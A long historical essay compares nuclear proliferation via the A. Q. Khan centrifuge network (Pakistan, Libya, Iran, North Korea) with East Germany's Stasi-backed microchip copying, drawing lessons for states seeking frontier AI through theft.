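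Some governments also had little desire to investigate closely. A West German diplomat called his country's controls "more than adequate", even though Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. Britain was more helpful, but in 1979 it agreed to sell India billions of pounds' worth of Jaguar strike aircraft. Craig argues that the sale added to the fear of India that made Pakistan want a bomb.

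The United States tried to make up for weak laws with diplomacy. By August 1981 it had sent about 300 formal requests asking governments to block particular sales. The campaign aimed to delay Pakistan by forcing it to make parts it would otherwise have bought. Richard Williamson, an official at the American arms control agency, judged it "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. He could point to several blocked sales, but in one case 1,000 of the French parts had already gone through. Williamson was not a neutral judge, because his agency had helped run the campaign. Pakistan also had enough uranium for its first bomb at the early end of the 1979 forecast, so a long delay seems unlikely.

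Political pressure might have done more, and the United States briefly applied it. In April 1979 it cut off aid under a law against unsafeguarded enrichment programmes. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, had told the American ambassador that experts could visit any site, but his foreign ministry refused to let them in. That June Robert Gallucci, a State Department official, drove to Kahuta and took photographs until guards challenged him and he told them he was on a picnic. He showed the pictures to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, who was "deeply shocked" at how much Pakistan had already built.

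In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the resistance. President Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". By April 1980, according to the CIA, Pakistani officials believed that Washington was "reconciled" to their having a nuclear weapons capability. They were more or less right:

- In 1981 the Reagan administration worked with Congress to waive the 1979 sanctions for five years, provided that Pakistan did not test a bomb, the National Security Archive reports.
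- In July 1982 Reagan sent a former deputy director of the CIA to confront Zia in secret about a new burst of purchasing. One of the administration's worries was that publicity would endanger aid to Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.
- From 1986 to 1989 the president certified every year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Perkovich writes that some officials thought this stretched the intelligence beyond recognition. The certificates stopped in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and major sanctions followed.

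The war in Afghanistan made the last stage of Pakistan's bomb programme easier, but Pakistan had built much of Kahuta before the Soviet invasion, and the American ambassador had already concluded in March 1979 that no pressure would make Zia give up the programme. Perkovich found no single action that would have stopped it, though he leaves open whether steady pressure on several fronts might have. Smaller states hoping to buy AI chips under embargo can take some encouragement from this history, since a government that detects smuggling may still have reasons to overlook it. But they can't count on being as useful to Washington as Pakistan was in the 1980s.

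### Kemp's argument that Pakistan did not need the theft

Khan's stolen designs were useful to Pakistan, but it could have managed without them if R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is right. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge of the kind that engineers developed in the 1960s, with no foreign help and no materials that exporters could control. The theft is usually considered decisive. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, an earlier Physics Today article that Kemp co-wrote, credits the Kahuta plant to Khan's design information and his contacts in Europe.

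Kemp's main evidence is the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year, and that by 2014 such a plant might cost as little as $20 million. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp therefore thinks it "misguided" to assume that most countries depend on imports to get the bomb.

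Some of what happened in Pakistan supports Kemp's argument. The engineers at Kahuta solved the vibration problem without the Dutch designs, and Pakistan learned to make inverters once it could no longer buy them freely. Engineers with those skills could perhaps have developed a simpler machine from the start. The theft may even have harmed the programme. Khan chose European machines that needed European parts, and buying those parts exposed the programme. A cruder machine that Pakistan could build from local materials would have enriched uranium more slowly but been much harder to detect.

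The best evidence for the usual account is Pakistan's record in the 1970s on the plutonium route, where it had no stolen plans. When France withdrew from the plutonium plant, it left what one analyst called an "empty shell", and the building stayed that way for decades. The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan put less effort into the plant once Kahuta was succeeding, but the plant's history suggests that Pakistan needed help.

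The states that succeeded alone are also a poor comparison for Pakistan. MIT News' *3 Questions* includes Italy and Sweden among its examples, and both had far more engineers and machine shops than Pakistan. Kemp says in the same interview that technology was once a real barrier that slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Khan took the designs in 1975, near the beginning of that period, so the theft could have mattered a great deal to Pakistan even if Kemp is right about the world of 2014.

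An older document fits both views. According to the National Security Archive, a once-secret report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a small centrifuge plant covertly, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly. If that is right, Pakistan could have enriched uranium without Khan's designs, but the theft let it do so sooner.

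### How much sooner

How much time the theft saved depends on what Pakistan would have done without Khan. If it had stayed with plutonium, the CIA study of April 1978 is a useful guide, because its analysts did not know about the centrifuges. They thought the odds were against a Pakistani bomb "perhaps for the next decade or longer", which means 1988 at the earliest. Compared with 1983, the theft would have saved at least five years. But the analysts also thought Pakistan might build a crude plutonium plant of its own in about five years, and on that schedule the theft saved almost nothing. The longer estimate seems more accurate, since the plutonium would have had to come from a reactor under international inspection. However, the analysts probably underrated Pakistan's determination, because they wrongly thought Zia cared less about the bomb than Bhutto had.

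Pakistan might instead have developed a centrifuge itself. With the stolen designs, Khan's team took about two and a half years to get a machine working, and Pakistan then took roughly five more to build the plant and produce enough uranium. The designs mostly shortened the first stage. If that stage would have taken two or three times as long without them, the theft saved two and a half to five years. The supplier list probably saved some time in the second stage too. If Kemp's argument applies fully to Pakistan in 1975, the total time saved could be two years or less.

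A reasonable guess is that the stolen designs saved Pakistan three to five years, though the true figure could be much lower or higher. That is probably more than espionage saved the Soviet Union, which had many more scientists of its own.

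## Libya, Iran and North Korea as buyers of the same centrifuges

Once Pakistan's plant was running, A. Q. Khan started selling the technology he had taken from the Netherlands. He worked through middlemen in several countries, and between 1987 and 2003 their network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya never enriched any uranium, and Iran needed about twenty years to get a plant working. By 2010 North Korea had a hall full of centrifuges, which surprised an American scientist who visited that year.

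Few historical cases better show how much different buyers gain from the same stolen design, but the comparison is rough. The three packages differed, and we know far more about Libya, which opened its programme to inspectors, than about North Korea, which expelled them.

### What each state bought

The Libyan and Iranian dates below come mostly from two International Atomic Energy Agency reports, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). For North Korea, the main sources are *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), a statistical study of nuclear assistance, and *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010), a report by a former director of Los Alamos.

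| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with Khan or his network | January 1984 | 1986 or 1987 | By the 1990s |
| Main deliveries | 1997 to 2003 | 1987, then 1994 to 1996 | From about 1997 |
| First centrifuge that worked | October 2000 | End of the 1990s | Unknown |
| Working plant | Never | 2007 | 2010, by its own account |
| Exposure | Late 2003 | 2002 to 2003 | Admitted in 2009, shown in 2010 |

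Libya bought the most complete package. It had turned Khan down in 1984 because the official who met him thought the work too demanding for Libya's industry and scientists. Around 1990 it paid for information on his basic centrifuge and decided it had overpaid. It came back in 1995, and two years later received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model, then raised the order to 10,000. The network also sold it a precision machine workshop and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon.

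Libya achieved very little with the equipment it bought. It began to assemble three small cascades, which are groups of linked centrifuges, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. It told inspectors that it had never put uranium into a centrifuge. Parts for the advanced model began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but none of the rotating parts came with them. When Libya gave up the programme a year later, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates (Hymans, 2013, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*).

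Iran had first tried to buy nuclear plants openly. Contracts worth about $10 billion lapsed after its 1979 revolution, and most foreign suppliers turned it away when it tried again in the 1980s. In 1987 it bought drawings and some components of two dismantled centrifuges on the black market. A second deal followed in 1993. The parts were poor, so the network compensated Iran in 1996 with drawings for the more advanced model. Iran did not use those drawings for six years because, its officials said, it still lacked the skills to build the machine. By November 2007 it had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges, nearly 3,000 in all, and had fed uranium into every cascade, although at a lower rate than inspectors expected from a plant of that design.

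North Korean officials had denied having any enrichment programme on all six of Hecker's previous visits to the country. On 12 November 2010 they led him to an observation window above what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. He had expected a "couple of dozen", according to the Arms Control Association. They said they had started building in April 2009 and had finished a few days before his visit. He had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running. Engineers normally need much longer to bring so many centrifuges into operation, he noted, so North Korea had probably practised somewhere else first.

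### Why the results differed

Libya and Iran are the most useful pair to compare because for a time they were dealing with the same goods. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of what the network delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996.

Libya got a single centrifuge to spin about three years after its 1997 delivery, and Iran took three to five years after its own. Libya had the advantage of preassembled machines, but it was not obviously worse than Iran at this stage, so this step does not explain the difference between their programs.

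The countries diverged at the next stage, when each needed thousands of centrifuges. Iran learned to make the parts, mostly in workshops that belonged to its military industries. A private contractor who worked on the advanced model in 2002 said he found nearly all of his materials inside the country. Libya had no comparable industry. It tried to make up for this by buying the machine workshop, but it still depended on the network for the centrifuges themselves, so its programme could work only if every component arrived. The network had not delivered the rotating parts by the time the programme ended.

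Money cannot explain the difference. A reviewer of *Unclear Physics* in The New York Review of Books writes that Libya started with almost nothing, but the oil boom let it buy what it needed. The book, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, is the most detailed comparison of the Libyan and Iraqi programmes. It argues that state capacity did much to decide both outcomes, according to the Wilson Center's summary of a seminar on the book. State capacity here means having institutions that can plan a long technical project, staff it and notice when it is going wrong. Libya's institutions were weak, and it kept reorganising the bodies in charge of its nuclear work between 1986 and 2003.

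Muammar Gaddafi's commitment to the bomb is harder to judge. The same reviewer thinks he was ambivalent about it and always put the regime's ideology first, but his order for 10,000 centrifuges shows he was not indifferent. He may have wanted the weapon but not an independent technical organisation that could build it. That would fit a pattern Braut-Hegghammer describes in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, in which dictators who dominate state institutions are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them.

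Low political priority explains much of Iran's slowness. Iran told inspectors that only three researchers worked on centrifuges from 1987 to 1993, and that staffing stayed low until 1997. If that is true, the usual figure of twenty years overstates the technical difficulty. Counting from 1997, Iran took about ten years to get its plant working, but it suspended enrichment for part of that time under agreements with European governments. It resumed in January 2006, according to the 2007 American intelligence estimate, which the Acronym Institute reprinted. Without the suspension, the serious effort may have taken seven or eight years. Iran was still slower than Pakistan, which took about seven years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. In 2007 Iran was making only the low-enriched uranium that reactors use.

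The figure of three researchers may be too low, since Iran had an obvious interest in making its early work look small. The IAEA called this part of Iran's account "not inconsistent" with the evidence, a phrase inspectors use when they have found nothing to contradict a statement but lack the information to confirm it.

North Korea had advantages that Libya and Iran lacked. It had run a reactor and separated plutonium, and Hecker estimated its stock at 24 to 42 kilograms, enough for four to eight simple bombs. Its leaders had treated nuclear weapons as essential for years. Analysts whom Hecker cites found that its technicians had also trained at Khan's own laboratory in Pakistan. Such training is about the best way to pass on tacit knowledge, and it may have been worth more to North Korea than any shipment of parts. Even so, Hecker could not work out how the country had got so far, and he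 had little idea which components it could make itself.

North Korea had experienced engineers, some industry, determined leaders and direct training. Iran had industry and, eventually, determination, while Libya had money. Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because they all favored the states that got further. The comparison does rule out the designs as the main obstacle, since Libya had those too.

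### Why later programmes took longer

Jacques Hymans, an American political scientist, thinks Libya was typical. He counts seventeen "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects, meaning those that a country's top leaders had clearly committed to. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about seventeen years on average. If technology were the main barrier, one would expect the later projects to have done better, because by then the science had become public and a black market had grown up.

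Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists and engineers work well when they control their own work and feel committed to its goal. Governments with strong professional bureaucracies tend to give them that freedom. In states Hymans calls neopatrimonial, a "big man" rules through personal loyalty and can easily interfere in technical decisions, and the more he wants the bomb, the more he will interfere. Hymans rejects lack of money as an explanation because the countries that failed had started out richer, with an average income per head of $5,520, against $3,773 for those that succeeded. He also doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause of the slowdown, which began well before the early 1990s, when inspections were still weak.

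In his account, foreign help speeds up good programmes, does much less for bad ones, and can even do harm. Argentina's president Juan Perón hired an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, who built a laboratory on an island in the Andes and announced in the early 1950s that he had achieved controlled fusion. He had misread his own experiment. Perón's support for him had also turned Argentina's own physicists against the government. A government that tries to buy know-how without experts of its own will have trouble telling a good foreign expert from a fraud.

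Specialists disagree most about Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars on enrichment in the 1980s and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. IAEA inspectors concluded in 1997 that, without the Gulf War, Iraq might have had a bomb made from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even this overestimated Iraq, because distrustful leaders had damaged the scientists' morale and the programme depended on unreliable foreign suppliers. Braut-Hegghammer's view is closer to the inspectors'. In the words of the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2017), which hosted a talk on her book, Iraq "almost developed nuclear weapons". Both views imply that Saddam Hussein managed the programme badly, but they differ greatly on what a badly run state could achieve with another five years.

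Other specialists mostly accepted Hymans's view that a slowdown had happened and that bad management was one cause, but they were less sure about the politics behind it. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews of his book, Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that Stalin's Soviet Union was a neopatrimonial state and still ran the second most efficient nuclear project in history. Maoist China also succeeded quickly. Gaurav Kampani argued that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Iraq was short of technical staff and its industry was weak, which would explain the failure without any meddling by Saddam. Kampani also asked why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

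Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can overcome. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected his scientists from Mao's politics and finished three years ahead of schedule. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can attribute any success in a badly governed state to a capable manager. Hymans himself calls his numerical measure of government quality very crude.

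The averages are also fragile, because only three programmes have succeeded since 1970. One of them, South Africa's, was fairly quick, so the seventeen-year average mostly reflects Pakistan and North Korea. The seven early successes include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Countries with the best scientists and the most industry went first, so later programmes would have been slower even if they had all been well run. Kampani's explanation therefore seems at least as strong as Hymans's, though the two are hard to separate in practice because states with weak industry often have weak institutions too.

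A state that hopes to catch up through theft needs a generation to fix a shortage of engineers, but it could in principle fix bad management with one good appointment, as China did.

### Does foreign help make a bomb more likely?

Case studies cover a handful of countries, usually the dramatic ones. Statistical studies compare those that received help with all those that did not.

Kroenig recorded which of 156 countries received "sensitive" assistance from another state between 1945 and 2000, meaning help with weapon design, a significant quantity of bomb-grade material, or help in building plants that could produce it. Twelve countries had. He estimated that a country with such assistance had about eight times the chance of getting the bomb in a given year as one without it, allowing for wealth, industry, military rivals, allies and type of government. Industrial capacity mattered more.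 A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the chance of one below that level.

These multiples rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. By a rough count, a quarter of the twelve recipients acquired them, compared with about 4 per cent of other countries. Libya and Iran also received assistance but did not acquire weapons.

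The main difficulty is selection. Suppliers choose whom to help, and states that ask for help usually want a bomb already, so they might have succeeded more often even without it. When Kroenig compared only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the risk with assistance was still more than four times as high. He also matched each recipient with a similar country that had received nothing, and the estimated effect grew. But researchers can match countries only on things they can measure, which leaves out how determined a government was and whether a supplier privately judged that its ally was likely to succeed. Kroenig had earlier found that states tend to help countries with which they share an enemy, which is a good reason to suspect that recipients were unusual.

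Kroenig's result is also weak evidence about theft. He counts Pakistan as a recipient because France and China helped it, and his data leave out Khan's thefts. The French help was for a plutonium plant that Pakistan never finished. A willing supplier can provide skilled workers and training, which theft does not. French engineers built Israel's reactor and trained its scientists, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was fully working, according to Kroenig. An eightfold effect is therefore probably too high for stolen designs. Khan's sales fall somewhere between theft and assistance, because his customers could and sometimes did ask questions.

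Adding later years could mislead in another way. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and since Kroenig lists it as a recipient of Pakistani help, a longer dataset would count the test as a success for assistance. But the bomb used plutonium from a programme that began before the country's dealings with Khan.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds. Selection is an even greater worry here, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements first. Iran, for example, tried to buy civilian plants before it went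 to the black market.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found a different result for nuclear power. States that had power reactors, or were building them, were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and those that sought weapons were not significantly more likely to get them. Miller accepts that reactors add to a country's skills but thinks that politics cancels the benefit. Reactors attract attention from inspectors and intelligence agencies, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be right, since many of the agreements Fuhrmann studied involved training or research and would have attracted much less attention than a power station.

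Hymans thinks the average effect of help hides the important variation, because help should do a lot for a well-run programme and little for a badly run one. He cites supporting statistical work by Alexander Montgomery. Khan's customers fit this pattern fairly well, although Kroenig's figure for industrial capacity would have predicted much the same ranking.

### How the network came apart

Khan's network depended on many outsiders. He supplied the know-how, and intermediaries placed orders with manufacturers and arranged delivery. The IAEA traced the entities behind the Libyan order to thirteen countries, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland and Turkey. An intelligence service could watch or recruit any of the suppliers and shipping agents.

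George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in February 2004 that American and British spies had penetrated Khan's network over several years. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked with a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts, later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about a shipment to Libya. In October 2003 the German owner of the cargo ship BBC China diverted it to an Italian port at the request of Western governments. Officials there found containers of centrifuge parts bound from Dubai to Libya. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its weapons programmes, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

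Libya's envoys had opened talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, seven months before officials stopped the ship, so the seizure probably did not persuade Libya on its own. But it did make it much harder for Libya to hide how far the programme had gone, or to keep buying while it negotiated.

A large procurement network can go years without being caught. Iran made its first purchase in 1987, but the IAEA did not start investigating its undeclared work until late 2002. Libya received its centrifuges in 1997 and uranium hexafluoride in 2000 and 2001, and in 2004 inspectors were still trying to find out where the uranium had come from, the Arms Control Association reported. Intelligence services may have known about some deliveries and let them continue in order to learn more, which protects a source but also gives the buyer more time.

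Small purchases seem to have been easier to hide than large ones. A few drawings and a box of parts could pass unnoticed for fifteen years, but an order for 10,000 centrifuges needed a factory, a steady supply of special materials and regular shipping. Iran's contractor on the advanced model bought 150 magnets without difficulty, but suppliers cancelled its later orders for tens of thousands. Miller similarly argues that the regular foreign purchases of civilian programmes give intelligence agencies more chances to collect information and place agents.

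North Korea is the exception. Its 2,000 centrifuges stood undetected in the middle of a site that foreign analysts watched by satellite. Its program had fewer foreigners who could betray it, and a centrifuge hall fits inside an ordinary industrial building. Hecker thought only the supply of special materials and equipment would limit how many more halls North Korea could build.

Stopping the network did not recover everything it had sold. Inspectors could remove Libya's equipment, but much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. The IAEA called this a matter of serious concern because electronic files are easier to use and pass on, and nobody could be sure how many copies the middlemen had kept.

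## East Germany's copied microchips, 1977 to 1990

From 1977 until its collapse, East Germany tried to build a modern microchip industry, largely by copying products that Western governments would not let it buy. It was a communist state of about 16 million people, with a long industrial tradition and one of the world's most productive technical spy services. This is the closest historical precedent for a smaller state that wants frontier AI, mainly because the technology kept advancing. Iran could work on a stolen centrifuge design for twenty years and still end up with something useful, but a memory chip was out of date in about three years.

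### The decision of 1977

Erich Honecker, who became East Germany's leader in 1971, at first moved money away from high technology and into housing and consumer goods. He changed course because foreign buyers increasingly expected machine tools to come with electronic controls, and East German electronics were poor. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was "up to nine years" behind the world's best in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin. The party made the field a priority that year, and in early 1978 it set up a state conglomerate in Erfurt to make chips.

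The programme was very expensive for a country of East Germany's size. Raymond Stokes's *Constructing Socialism* (2000) puts spending on microelectronics research and development at about 20 billion East German marks between 1981 and 1988. An East German mark was worth at most a quarter of a West German one, so this was perhaps 5 billion West German marks. In 1986 the leadership added a crash programme for the most advanced chips, with 2.2 billion marks for research and 6.4 billion for buildings and equipment by 1990. The country's two most senior economic officials, Günter Mittag and Gerhard Schürer, were still arguing about the programme in 1987.

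### What the Stasi supplied

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had a branch for stealing foreign technology, which by 1989 employed about 400 people, not counting its informants. State companies sent it lists of what they wanted. In November 1986, for example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and over the next two years informants delivered several items that partly met the request.

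The Stasi also bought equipment in breach of the Western embargo, which was slow and expensive. According to a Stasi report from the mid-1980s, embargoed goods from the American computer maker DEC cost 30 per cent more than the list price, and up to twice the list price if they fell under the strictest rules. In early 1988 officials in Bulgaria, an East German ally, held up a DEC computer on its way to East Germany. That summer a Bulgarian export company offered, unprompted, to sell the East Germans a computer of the same model for $2.15 million. The East Germans bought it, and Stokes thinks it was probably the same machine.

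Some of the best help came from Toshiba, which willingly sold East Germany equipment and expertise in the late 1970s. In 1981 the head of the Erfurt conglomerate asked the company why so many of his memory chips were failing. By early 1982 Toshiba was pulling back under pressure from the Reagan administration. Spies couldn't easily replace the help of Toshiba's engineers, though they could replace the documents it had supplied.

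East Germany did manage to copy some complicated machines. In the early 1980s Robotron, its main computer maker, started and abandoned several designs of its own for a more powerful computer. At the end of 1985 the ministry in charge lost patience and ordered an exact copy of DEC's VAX 11/780. Robotron's engineers asked to copy something newer, because the VAX would be ten years old by the time they finished. The ministry insisted on the older machine because East German factories could make three quarters of its components. Robotron had a working copy in less than two years, and Stokes thinks it would have been very useful to East German industry if the country had lasted.

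### The megabit chip

The one-megabit memory chip was a much harder target. It held about a million bits, or some 35 typewritten pages, and was close to the best on the market. On 12 September 1988 the engineers presented it to Honecker and the Politburo, with a circuit diagram on sheets of paper several metres long. East Germans joked about the chip's size, according to the weekly Jungle World.

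It is not clear which chip Honecker received. According to a computer museum's catalogue entry, Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, staff swapped the original for a similar component shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has the original. Stokes suspects that the sample Honecker took to Moscow that autumn came from the West. But the engineers probably did make a working chip, since the research centre in Dresden later produced it in small batches. Total output by 1990 was around 50,000 chips.

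Each one would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western equivalent, Marotz writes. By then, Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years and was developing a four-megabit chip. East Germany's older chips were also expensive to make. A 64-kilobit chip cost about 40 marks, compared with 4.50 marks in the West, and a 256-kilobit chip cost 534 marks, compared with 5 to 7.

East Germany's cost disadvantage grew from about nine times to about ninety times in one chip generation. Part of that increase is misleading, because any new chip is expensive to make in early production, and the Western prices came from mature production. The comparisons may also treat East and West German marks as equal, which would exaggerate the gap by a factor of about four. Even after generous corrections, no foreign customer would have bought these chips at a price that covered their production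 cost.

### Why a copied design was not enough

An engineer who takes a chip apart can see its circuits but not how the factory made them. The economist Joseph Berliner wrote in 1976, in a passage Stokes quotes, that a chip's physical form "gives no clue to the closely controlled manufacturing technology required to produce it".

The hardest part of manufacturing is yield, the share of chips that work. A speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip, which is why factories make them in clean rooms with filtered air. In the simplest textbook model, the yield is

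Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The East German megabit chip measured about 0.65 square centimetres. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, about 52 per cent of such chips would work. With five, only about 4 per cent would, so each working chip would cost thirteen times as much. (These defect rates are illustrative, not East German data.) A stolen design fixes A but does nothing about D, which depends on the cleanliness of the factory, the purity of the materials and the skill of the operators.

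According to East Germany's own reports, its factories still could not reliably produce the 64-kilobit chip with acceptable yields at the end of 1987, less than a year before the megabit ceremony. That chip was two generations older than the megabit chip, and the country had had its design for years.

Western chipmakers could buy their machines from dozens of specialised companies, which also sent engineers and spare parts. East Germany had to build the machines itself, get them from the Soviet Union or buy them covertly. In early 1988 the megabit project lacked about half of the equipment it needed for pilot production and was about 30 per cent short of staff. Soviet machines arrived late, worked badly or did not arrive at all. Machines bought covertly came without the maker's support, so a breakdown could mean another covert purchase. In January 1989 the Stasi reported that mass production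 of the megabit chip was at risk because a single embargoed machine, which its agents had already bought in the United States, was stuck in Argentina.

Each generation of chips also took more work to develop. Intel needed nine person-months to develop its first microprocessor, which it announced in 1971. Its first 32-bit processor, in 1981, took 100 person-years, or more than 130 times as much. Intel could pay for this out of growing sales. East Germany had a shrinking population and almost no sales outside the Soviet bloc. In early 1988 its four-megabit project had 20 of the 100 researchers it was supposed to have.

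### Copying a moving target

The Soviet Union had made a similar bet on computers. In 1969 it and its allies, including East Germany, officially began a joint programme to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, the dominant family of large computers. Compatibility was attractive because it would let the machines run the huge stock of software already written for IBM's. Stokes dates the programme's first computer to 1974, ten years after IBM announced the System/360 and four years after it announced the successor. Later programmes copied DEC's smaller machines and then IBM's personal computer.

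| Western product | Date in the West | Copy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964 | 1974 | Ten years |
| DEC VAX 11/780 | 1977 | 1987 | Ten years |
| Intel 32-bit processor | 1981 | Planned for 1990 | Nine years |
| Toshiba one-megabit memory | 1986 | Sample in 1988 | Two years, but only to a sample |

East Germany's lag in microchips hardly changed. It was up to nine years behind in 1977, and in the mid-1980s it was planning to match Intel's 1981 processor in 1990. The lag looks shorter for the megabit chip only because an East German sample is being compared with Japanese mass production.

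More effort did not help East Germany much, because a copier usually has to wait for the original to appear. If copying then takes five years and the leader brings out a new generation every three, each copy arrives two years after its original has become obsolete. Cutting the copying time to four years still leaves the copy a year late. The copier gets a current product only if it can copy in less than three years or steal the design well before launch. The same reasoning applies to a state that has to rebuild the AI models it steals, because AI developers replace their models much faster than chipmakers replaced memory chips.

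Scholars disagree about whether copying or the planned economy kept the Soviet bloc behind. Critics of copying argue that it tied the bloc to IBM's choices and gave its engineers less practice at making their own. Others blame planning because the bloc was already behind in 1970, when semiconductors made up only 19 per cent of East Germany's output of electronic components, compared with nearly a third in the United States and Britain five years earlier. W. R. Lee and Nigel Swain, who compared the East German and Hungarian computer industries, saw the copied machines as a symptom of a system that could not innovate. Raymond Bentley, an economist, also blamed central planning, but he thought microelectronics had taken far too much money from other industries as well.

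Robotron's experience mostly supports the second view. Before the ministry ordered it to copy the VAX, its own designs had failed because suppliers could not provide the components and the engineers could not settle on priorities. But by then East German engineers had been copying IBM for more than a decade, so copying may have partly caused their trouble with original designs.

Stokes puts more weight on the country's size. He thinks East Germany should have left the most advanced chips to richer countries and concentrated on getting simpler electronics into ordinary factories. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the company that became Sony had 120 employees when it started making transistors in 1954, although unlike East Germany it could sell to the whole world.

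### How much the espionage was worth

The best evidence on whether East Germany benefited from the spying comes from *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), which used a Stasi database that survived the end of the regime by luck. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants sent from the West between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and some keywords for each. Many entries were probably worthless. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, and Stokes found that one agent's file held mostly West German railway timetables and company brochures.

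Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industrial sectors. Computers and electronics had by far the most, with about 100,000. They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity in both Germanies, which is the output that differences in labour and capital do not explain. Their question was whether West Germany's lead shrank faster in sectors where East Germany had recently received more stolen information. In simplified form, they estimated

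change in gap = ρ × (items ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (initial gap) + sector and year effects,

where the gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. The change is over three years, and the items are those that arrived in the three years before. They put ρ at −0.049, which means that one more item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items, narrowed it by about 7 per cent.

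The Stasi chose its targets, so if it sent spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, the spying would look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this bias in two ways. One estimate relied on informants already in place in 1970, before the Stasi's later priorities could have influenced where they worked. Another relied on informants who stopped reporting, often because they had lost their jobs or retired. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also tested whether East German spying was correlated with West Germany's lead over 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the material, and found no consistent pattern. These are good checks, though the study still rests on 16 sectors in one pair of countries.

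The total effect is much less certain than its direction. The 2017 version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been about 6 per cent lower in 1989. The published version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) puts the figure at 13.3 per cent, and *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) cites the same research for a figure of 9.5 per cent. The underlying estimate changed little between versions, from 6.9 to 7.3 percentage points per standard deviation, according to *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The total therefore probably depends a lot on how one models East Germany without espionage.

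East German productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year on average in these data. At that rate, the 6 to 13 per cent gained over two decades of continuous spying equals roughly four to nine years of growth. This conversion is rough and covers all of industry, not just chips.

In computers and electronics, spying only slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany. West Germany was about 4.8 times as productive as East Germany in this sector in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the 1989 figure would have been 6.6. This fits the history of the chips well, since East Germany worked hard to catch up and ended up about as far behind as it started.

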